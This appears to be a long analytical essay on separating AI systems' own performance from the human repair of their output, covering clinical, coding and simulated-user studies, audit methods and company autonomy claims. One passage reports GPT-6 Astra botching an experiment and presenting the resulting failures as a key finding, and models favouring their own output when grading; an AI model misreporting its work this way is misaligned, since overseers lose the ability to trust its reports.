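People using language models got much worse results than the models did alone in an Oxford-led trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name a condition that might be responsible and decide what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models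 alone chose the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them.

Only part of this gap is spoiling, where the chatbot named the right condition and the user gave a different answer. Users also left out symptoms, and then the chatbot's own answer could be wrong. The 94.9% is how the models scored alone when given a complete written description, which patients rarely provide. To help someone who leaves out half of their symptoms, a good chatbot has to ask for the rest, and these older models often didn't.

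*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but beat both when the people were better than the AI.

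In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds, and with the AI's help they scored 69% and 90%. Anyone who took the joint results for the AI's own would underrate it by 4 points on reviews and overrate it by 17 on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it.

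The pattern persists with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and they included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend not to cover the latest models.

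Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helped its users, but not whether it would have done better without them.

Trials with doctors had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials of GPT-4 and a 2026 trial of AI used for a first or second opinion. In the 2026 trial and one of the GPT-4 trials, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but doctors with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. These results give no sign that the doctors repaired much of the AI's work, though they don't show that the doctors made its results worse.

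A study of skin-disease questions gives enough detail to count the repairs. For Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

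| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |

The AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%). The doctors corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers (34%) but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (10%), so the AI would have done better alone than with the doctors. In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's right one.

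The AI might score lower than 87.5% on new cases, because the questions came from public tests that its underlying model, Llama 4 Scout, may have seen in training. The doctors also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Even so, a hospital that knew only the 82.6% figure would have underrated the AI on these questions by about five percentage points.

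The objection therefore holds for many experiments, but less clearly for everyday use. In experiments, researchers usually decide which tasks the AI gets and score every answer. At work, the AI looks better because people keep some of the hardest tasks away from it and its wrong answers may go unnoticed.

### Expertise, time and visible errors

Experience helps people reject wrong advice, but it can still mislead experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced group 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

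The researchers made up the suggestions and made the first ten correct to win the radiologists' trust, so a real product might have less influence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, also found that more training strongly protected doctors against automation bias, but it included only 20 trainee doctors.

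People without the relevant knowledge may have little chance of repairing a capable AI's errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. The AI got about 31% of the questions wrong, but the AI was wrong and the majority of people were right on only 8.9% of all questions. So even someone who knew exactly when to prefer the majority's answer would have fixed fewer than three in ten of the AI's errors.

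Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. They gained mainly by adopting the AI's right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance.

Novices can also do worse than the AI they use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models scored below the models alone on many tests, possibly because the novices relied too little on the models.

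Checking takes time, and people differ in how much of it they do. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor with 20 notes a day would spend an hour and a half editing. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors, including 141 who used AI note-taking. Of these users, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Differences in software or patients may explain some of this variation, but two neighbouring surgeries using the same product could easily have very different repair rates.

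Time pressure can make people's errors larger without making them accept wrong advice more often. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* abandoned a right judgement for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure. When they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

Some errors are hard to spot no matter how long someone looks. A wrong dose in a medical note is visible on the page, but a reader can catch a missing allergy only by remembering that the patient mentioned it. People also defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to check, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

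Sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 decisions in which the doctor started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, since a doctor who already found the AI's answer plausible might read its sources more generously. But a link to a source is not enough to make people catch errors.

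### The wish to look competent

People may reject good advice because they worry about how accepting it would look. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), 450 freelancers on the job marketplace Upwork sorted images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would assess them afterwards, and 30% would be offered the same job again at double the pay.

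Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the first, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They followed the AI less often without being more selective about when to follow it. If an employer had started recording switches halfway through a project, accuracy would probably have dropped, and the employer might have blamed the AI.

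All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same job with the same AI. Reassuring the specialist that the workers had good records, and telling the workers about this reassurance, did not remove the effect. The workers mostly feared that relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. This fear may have been reasonable. When Almog had returning workers rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

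Employers can also push people towards the AI. In Allegheny County, screeners used to investigate 58% of the families who would have met the threshold for a mandatory investigation. That rose to 71% after the county introduced the tool and required screeners to ask a supervisor before overriding it. Both changes came at once, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the supervisor rule. Rules like this make it harder to override the AI whether it is right or wrong, so they probably reduce both spoiling and repair.

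### Losing track of the code

People who let an AI do more of the work may become less able to repair that work later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and spent up to 20 minutes adding features to it without the agent.

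The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but understood their code much less well. They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of that code, the students who had used the agent did worse.

The study did not test whether these students would miss more of an agent's errors, but they probably would. The screeners in Allegheny County could correct a score because they knew the job and had other information about the family. A programmer who doesn't know what a piece of code is supposed to do has much less information to work with when an agent breaks it.

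Students who pasted in their prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least, though weaker students may have been more inclined to work that way. Both tools used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Nobody had told the students they would be asked about their code, so they had little reason to study it, as is probably true of many programmers with a deadline.

Help from an AI does not always leave people less capable. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with discs on 64 squares. Those with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without. When everyone then played without AI, the two groups did about equally well, so the first group had learned little from the AI but were no worse at the game than the others.

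In the coding study, the students could tell that they understood less, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. A company that asked its programmers which tool they liked would probably choose the agent too, and might not find out how little the programmers understood until they had to fix something the agent had written.

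## How can the AI's own performance be separated from the repair?

An office can measure its AI's standalone performance directly, or work it out from the assisted performance and the rates at which staff correct the AI's errors and spoil its correct outputs. No single method measures all of these well, so the office will probably have to combine several.

### Running the AI alone

The most direct method is to give the AI the same tasks without human help and score the results. This estimates standalone performance as long as the tasks include those that people usually keep away from the AI, and the answer key doesn't come from the AI's own corrected outputs. Where a mistake could hurt someone, testers can use copies of old cases so that nobody acts on the answers.

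Deciding what counts as help is harder. Somebody has to write the task down, and writing it well is part of the work. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 75 programming tasks in two forms. In one, the agent got complete instructions at the start. In the other, it got a vague request, and a language model playing the user revealed the remaining requirements bit by bit. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with complete instructions and 26.7% with the simulated user. Some of the drop came from agents forgetting things the simulated user had told them. Even so, the 50.7% measures how well the AI does when someone knows exactly what they want and writes it all down, which few people do.

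Many agents also start with standing instructions. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 files of rules that software engineers at one large company had written for a coding agent. One such rule was to always check that a test builds before going on. Some of these rules probably exist because an agent once got something wrong. They change how the agent behaves in every later session, so writing them is closer to building the agent than to repairing its work. But a customer without such a file might get worse results, so anyone who publishes an "unaided" score should say what instructions the AI had.

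### Logging interventions, minutes and surviving output

A log of interventions shows how much help people give in normal use. It should record, for each one, the AI's original output, the final version, the person's reason for the change and the time it took. The reason matters because people also edit output when they have changed their minds about what they want, as the SWE-chat logs show. A log misses repairs that people make in their heads or in another program, and staff are unlikely to fill in a form about a five-second fix.

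Counting human time helps with comparisons between AI models. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the work that suited AI best, as programmers did in METR's earlier experiment. The pilot measures how much human time the newer model saved on one task, but it doesn't show what either model would have achieved with no human time.

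Tracking how much of the AI's output people keep is easier, because software can compare the first draft with the final version. It works best for finding output that people throw away. It is a poor measure of errors, since people delete good work they no longer need and keep bad work they haven't checked. The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance. For example, if the letter-writing software drafts a letter promising a customer a refund and an employee inserts the word "not", the edit reverses the meaning but keeps every word the AI wrote.

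### Planting errors and auditing accepted work

An office can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors and counting how many they fix. Suppose it plants 200 errors in the drafts and the reviewers fix 150, so their repair rate is about 75%. Over the same period, they also fix 90 real errors in 1,000 ordinary drafts. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the AI made about 120, and 30 got through. The AI's own error rate is therefore about 12%, although only 3% of the finished letters contain an error it made. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of tagged fish they catch.

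All this assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to spot. If they aren't, the same 90 corrections can mean very different things:

| Share of real errors that reviewers fix | Errors the AI made in 1,000 drafts | Errors that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 75% | 120 | 30 |
| 50% | 180 | 90 |

Planted errors are probably often easier to spot than the AI's own, because the person inventing them thinks of wrong dates and misspelt names, while the AI invents a plausible clause in a contract. Reusing errors the AI has made should help, although the office only knows about those that somebody noticed. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they know about the test. Because of chance, a test with 200 planted errors also leaves the true repair rate uncertain. It could easily be anywhere from 69% to 81%, which would put the AI's errors between about 111 and 130.

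The same test can measure how often reviewers spoil good drafts if the office includes drafts it knows are right. If reviewers ruin 4 of 400 such drafts, the spoiling rate is about 1%. At that rate, they would spoil about 9 of the AI's 880 good drafts, and roughly 96% of the finished letters would be fine.

It is better to report these two rates separately. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on coding agents focuses too much on what agents can do alone, and propose measuring how easy the agents' work is to check. One of their measures is how often a person's verdict on the output agrees with the correct one. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will score 90% on this measure.

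A random audit can test the assumption about planted errors. An auditor picks, say, 200 accepted letters at random and checks them much more thoroughly than the reviewers did. If 3% contain errors the AI made, that fits the estimate from the planted errors. If 9% do, the reviewers are catching only about half of the real errors, and the planted ones were too easy to spot.

The auditor should also see the AI's original drafts, to avoid blaming the AI for mistakes that people introduced. The auditor needs information the reviewers lacked, too. Someone auditing medical notes, for example, can't find a missing allergy without a recording of the appointment. Small audits are imprecise. If an audit finds six bad letters in 200, the measured rate is 3%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. An audit of this size would almost certainly miss a dangerous action that slips through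 once in 50,000 runs.

Watching people at work can reveal repairs that none of these methods would find, such as an airport employee mopping up after a robot. Observation is slow and usually covers few workplaces, and people may behave differently when someone is watching. A few days of observation before designing the log might be a sensible compromise, since otherwise the log will include only the kinds of repair its designer already knew about.

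### Tests that include people

Some researchers have built tests that compare the AI alone, people alone and the two together. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CentaurEval*, did this with programming tasks and 45 people, all of them students or recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each person did two tasks with AI and two without. The results for AI alone are for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, on 450 tasks:

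| Who did the task | Share solved |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| AI with procedural help only | 2.89% |
| People alone | 18.89% |
| People with AI | 31.11% |

In procedural help, a researcher stepped in when the software failed in predefined ways, but gave no advice about the problem. This raised the number of solved tasks from 3 to 13. Someone who restarts a stalled program might not think of it as helping, but evaluators have to state whether it was allowed.

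The AI's very low score is weak evidence of how well it handles ordinary programming, because Luo and colleagues chose the tasks for being too hard for AI. They kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of the examples and none of the other leading models solved more than 10%. They also note that newer models may be able to solve some of these tasks alone.

We also can't divide the 31% into a human share and an AI share. About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested, so the people weren't just repairing its code. The comparison does show that nearly all of the successes would disappear without the people, and about four in ten would disappear without the AI.

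Success rates also leave out how hard people had to work. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) propose scoring each session by its quality minus the user's effort, with both measured in standard deviations from the average for that task. A session with quality one standard deviation above average and effort one below would score 2. They measure effort in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each token the AI writes counts half as much as one the user writes, because reading is quicker than writing.

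They applied this to travel planning, data analysis and two other tasks. Travel plans in the top quality band used between 854 and 60,324 tokens, about a 70-fold range, but a success rate would count each as one success.

Users in the least productive quarter of sessions made an average of 0.83 repairs each, compared with 0.22 in the most productive quarter. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks because the productivity score penalises long sessions, which contain more of almost everything, including repairs. In the more productive sessions, the AI asked about as many probing questions in about half as many turns. This might have saved users some repairs, but an experiment would have to confirm it.

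User ratings are a poor substitute for measuring the effort a session takes. Of six kinds of rating, only satisfaction was reliably lower when sessions of the same quality took more effort. In one task, people were more confident in their results when the session had taken more effort.

Token counts miss some of the effort too. A traveller who spends an hour checking the AI's plan against airline websites adds nothing to the count. The score also only ranks sessions against each other, so it doesn't measure how good the plan would have been without the traveller.

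### Simulated users

Studies with real people are expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model play the user. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 recorded coding sessions into tests. A simulated user makes the original person's requests, but adjusts its timing and objections to what the agent being tested does. The paper reports how often each agent succeeds and how many times the simulated user had to correct it, counting a hint as a fifth of a correction. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs with an average of 1.38 corrections, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% with an average of 2.17.

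The 63% is still assisted performance. To see how much the corrections contributed, researchers could repeat the test with a simulated user who states new requirements but never points out a mistake. The test may also leave out the sessions with the most repair, because Wu and colleagues dropped any where the person wrote most of the final code.

A simulated user who is too helpful would also be repairing the agent's work. In SWE-INTERACT, for example, the simulated user has the complete requirements and can inspect the agent's files, so it can point out whatever is missing. A real user might not notice the omission until weeks later. Suppose an agent gets 60% of tasks right at the first attempt. If real users fix 40% of its failures, its final score is 76%. If a simulated user fixes 80% of them, the score is 92%, and the extra 16 points are due to the simulator.

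There is good evidence that simulated users make agents' tasks too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they often tried something else instead of objecting. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulators than with real people.

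Raghavendra and colleagues saw something similar when they changed their simulated user's personality. The original was modelled on the "expert nitpicker" common in SWE-chat, who is terse and reveals requirements gradually. When they replaced it with a neutral user who gave the requirements more readily, four of the five agents did better, and Opus 4.8 rose from 22.7% to 29.3%. About 12% of the reasons for failure that the researchers recorded were not really the agent's fault, because they were requirements the simulated user had never mentioned.

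A simulated user must do more than sound human. When people compared real and simulated users from SWE-Together, they mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. In a tougher test, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 sessions in *SWE-WhatIf* with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. If the simulated user is realistic, the agent that avoids those actions should usually do better.

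With Kim and colleagues' own simulator, it won 66% of the comparisons. With versions of the SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT simulators, it won 56% and 51%, neither clearly better than chance. The SWE-Together simulator often accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. The SWE-INTERACT simulator often asked for extra work that the real user hadn't requested, such as running the checks again, and Kim and colleagues' simulator did this in about half of its replays. Extra checks could catch errors that the real user would have missed. Kim and colleagues designed both the test and the winning simulator, so the others might do better in their original settings.

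They also combine success and user effort into one score, so the score doesn't separate the agent's performance from the user's repair. They multiply the share of goals met by the ratio of the real user's messages to the simulated user's, counting the opening request in both. If the real user sent five messages, an agent that meets 80% of the goals but needs a lot of help, with ten messages from the simulated user, scores 40%. An agent that meets only 40% of the goals with five messages gets the same score.

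Results also depend on which users the simulator imitates. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) argues that any interactive benchmark must state whose interactions it represents. A beginner would probably catch fewer of an agent's mistakes than a meticulous expert, so the same agent could do worse with a beginner.

### Grading the work before anyone fixes it

Another approach is to grade the AI's output as if an employee had handed it in, before anyone corrects it. The research group Epoch AI does this with tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie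 on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

These scores show that somebody would still have to repair the work, but not how long the repair would take. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, a summary of the previous round, caution that models may be meeting the easier requirements. In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. To fix this, a researcher would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions. Another model's chart was too cluttered, which a designer could probably fix much faster. Epoch AI could measure the repair directly by also recording how many minutes a person needed to bring each piece of work up to standard.

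Grading by hand is slow, but having the AI do it would be risky because the models in the November round preferred their own output to better human work. The choice of tasks also affects the average score. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and it has now partly automated that step. Dropping such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the scores will understate how much of Epoch AI's work the models can do.

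### What a claim of autonomy should disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

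Anthropic had said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). That addresses the suspicion of copying, but not whether a person guided the search. The size of the search doesn't show this either. The agents worked for almost 20,000 hours in total if they all ran throughout, but a biologist could have made the decisive contribution in ten minutes by telling them which kind of enzyme to look for or by picking one promising candidate out of hundreds.

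To show how much the agents did without human help, Anthropic would need to disclose the instructions they received, any earlier searches it had abandoned, what people told the agents during the work, and who chose this result from the others. The discovery would be just as real if people had guided the agents, but a laboratory that wanted to repeat the success would need to know whether the agents needed a biologist's guidance.

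The same goes for more ordinary claims. Anyone who publishes a success rate for an AI system should report at least:

- how many tasks there were, who chose them, and which ones people withheld or abandoned
- the success rate without human help, and the instructions the AI started with
- the success rate with human help on the same tasks
- how many outputs people changed, and how many of those changes fixed an error, spoiled a right answer or reflected a change of mind
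- how much time people spent preparing, checking and correcting, including contractors
- how many errors a random audit found in the accepted outputs
- who scored the results, and whether they had already seen the AI's answers

Some companies already publish part of this. OpenAI, for instance, estimates how many of its research tasks its agents complete without help. Others may call it a trade secret, as Waymo did with its remote assistance figures, but a clearly defined annual rate would reveal much less than the full logs.

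Collecting the figures takes time. If a letter takes three minutes to read, 200 letters with planted errors add ten hours of reading, and auditing another 200 takes at least ten more. That might be reasonable when the office gets a new version of the software, but probably not every month. Somebody also has to intercept the planted errors that reviewers miss, 50 in the example above, before they reach customers.

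The greater harm may be to the staff. A log that shows how many errors the AI made can also show which employee missed them and how long each person took. If managers use it to decide pay or dismissals, reviewers have a reason to hide their corrections or to approve whatever the AI produces. The freelancers in Almog's study followed the AI's advice less when they knew a specialist would see how often they did so, so monitoring can also distort what it is meant to measure. Luo and colleagues warn against relying on their own test for hiring or performance reviews.

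An employer can reduce the harm by logging for a sample week instead of all year, reporting results only for whole teams, and keeping the records from anyone who sets pay. But if only two people in an office check the letters, a team average doesn't protect either of them, so the employer may have to settle for a rougher estimate from a week of voluntary logging.

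## Does the need for repair shrink as AI improves?

An office that has measured how much its staff repair the AI's work must measure it again when the software changes. If each new version needed less repair than the last, the problem might eventually go away. Some of the people who have studied automation most closely think it won't, for different reasons.

### Why people might always be needed

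Gray and Suri, who studied ghost work, describe a "paradox of automation's last mile", where the last mile is the gap between what a machine can do and what people want from it. They assume that this gap will always exist, and that whenever engineers close part of it, companies attempt something more ambitious, which creates new tasks for people. For example, once software could recognise most faces, a company could use it to check drivers' selfies, but then someone had to handle the cases where it failed, such as when a driver had shaved off his beard.

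The first assumption is an extrapolation from the past. It would fail if an AI could do everything people wanted, including noticing its own mistakes, and nothing in the argument rules that out. The second assumption fits the history of AI well, but new tasks may need far fewer people than the old ones did.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli argues in *Waiting for Robots* (2025, first published in French in 2019) that companies keep promising full automation and postponing it. He reasons that AI learns from human examples and judgements, which go out of date as language, products and tastes change, and that companies often find it cheaper to split a job into small, badly paid tasks than to finish automating it.

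Even if both premises are true, they show only that AI will keep depending on human labour, and much of that labour is training, not repair. The second premise also depends on prices, because a company that pays people a few cents per label today will stop if software can do the same job for less.

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft, makes a different argument. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. So operators become less prepared for the rare emergency as automation improves.

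Something similar may be happening in AI research. OpenAI predicts in its September report *Research acceleration* (2026) that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

Bainbridge's argument applies less well where an AI's weaknesses differ from ours, because some of the cases that are hardest for the AI, and so are left for people, are easy for them. Control systems in 1983 failed in situations their designers had not foreseen, which were usually difficult for the operator too. A chatbot can write a good contract but put the wrong date on it, and anyone who reads the date can fix it.

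### Evidence that AI needs less help

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of times its staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If staff had intervened less only because they were paying less attention, success would probably not have risen, so this is some evidence that Claude needed less help. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and it could easily have missed the same errors the employees did.

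Growing trust may explain part of the fall. Across all Claude Code users, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of errors because people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users mostly approve each action in advance and interrupt Claude in about 5% of turns. Experienced users let it run without approval in more than 40% of sessions, twice as often as new users, but interrupt it in about 9% of turns. A team could therefore interrupt more often as it learns to supervise, even while the AI is improving. Many interruptions also aren't repairs. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause, the largest group,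 32%, included both corrections and cases where users added technical details they had left out. In another 7%, users already had enough help to continue by themselves.

OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring standalone performance. In a follow-up report in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents, without human intervention, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

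The September report describes an earlier version of OpenAI's method for deciding whether an agent had succeeded unaided. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose eventual outcome was uncertain. The number of hours is an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures come from an updated method, so these details may have changed.

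A result that is "unaided" in this sense can still depend on quite a lot of human work. A researcher chose the task and wrote the request, and any later repairs might be missing from the session record. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also make the agents look more capable than they are, because tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier for an agent to check as it works.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could greatly affect the success rate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers had at first delegated only these coding tasks, then switched to a mix with 39% monitoring, the success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. A shift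 that large is unlikely, but the September report lists monitoring among the uses that grew notably between January and August.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a comparable estimate from Anthropic, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, so these tasks may include a lot of human repair.

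Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than at benchmarks. If benchmark scores are extrapolated, the best AI on 1 September should have been able to complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may arise because researchers can give AI vague or impossible tasks, which benchmarks normally don't include. Still, anyone who used benchmark scores to predict when they could stop checking an agent's work would probably stop too early.

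### Fewer repairs per task, more repairs in total

The companies' figures describe how often a task needs help. Gray, Suri and Casilli are mostly concerned with how much human work there is in total, and Bainbridge with how hard it is. These can move in different directions, as in this invented office:

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to the AI | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that need repair | 20% | 8% |
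| Number of repairs | 200 | 400 |
| Minutes per repair | 10 | 15 |
| Total repair time | 33 hours | 100 hours |
| Repair time per task | 2 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

The software has clearly improved, and the office gets five times as much work from it. But the person who repairs its work now spends three times as long on repairs, and each one is harder. If they complained that the new version had made things worse, a manager looking at the 8% would find that hard to believe.

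Use of AI is growing fast. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did not complete unaided fell from 77% to 54%. The number of tasks they did not complete unaided would still have risen if researchers delegated over 43% more tasks of that length. The Rundown AI mentions an elevenfold increase in the time agents run per researcher. Agents may be working longer on each task, but such a large increase suggests that the number of tasks also grew by more than 43%.

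An organisation's employees have limited time for repairs. If faulty outputs increase beyond what they can repair, the organisation has to hire more people, delegate less to the AI or leave some errors in place. The number of recorded repairs might then level off because staff have run out of time, and look like progress in the AI.

The total amount of human help can also go down. According to OpenAI's September report, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers asked coding agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The teams were mostly helping with OpenAI's research systems, not repairing AI output, but the decline shows that one kind of support work can shrink even while people run more experiments than ever.

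How often users push back also depends on the kind of work. Newer chat models fail much less often than old ones, but users of coding agents still object in nearly half of their prompts.

The difficulty of each repair is harder to track because few people record it. A recent case suggests how difficult repairs can be. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in an argument and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Changing a sign is quick, but finding the wrong one in a new proof and working out which other results depend on it takes far more knowledge than correcting the day of a meeting.

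### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a mathematical reason why human effort might keep growing with the size of a task, however good the AI gets. The model treats a task as a series of *E* decisions. A fraction of them, ν, are new, in the sense that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. People have to explain what they want for each new decision, check the output, correct errors and divide the work into pieces. If each of these costs a fixed amount per decision on average, total human effort is

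*H* = (ν + *c*<sub>v</sub> + *c*<sub>c</sub> + *c*<sub>d</sub>) × *E*

where the three *c* terms are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing. A better AI makes the bracket smaller, but a task twice as big still takes twice the effort. Effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms are zero.

This is a weaker argument for permanent repair than it seems. In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are new, and human effort is 0.84 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of explaining one new decision. Liang's settings imply that about 0.49 units of this are correction. With a more capable AI that catches 80% of its own errors, total effort falls to 0.36 units and correction to 0.04. That cuts repair by over 90%, and most of the remaining effort is people explaining what they want, which they would also have to do with a very good human assistant.

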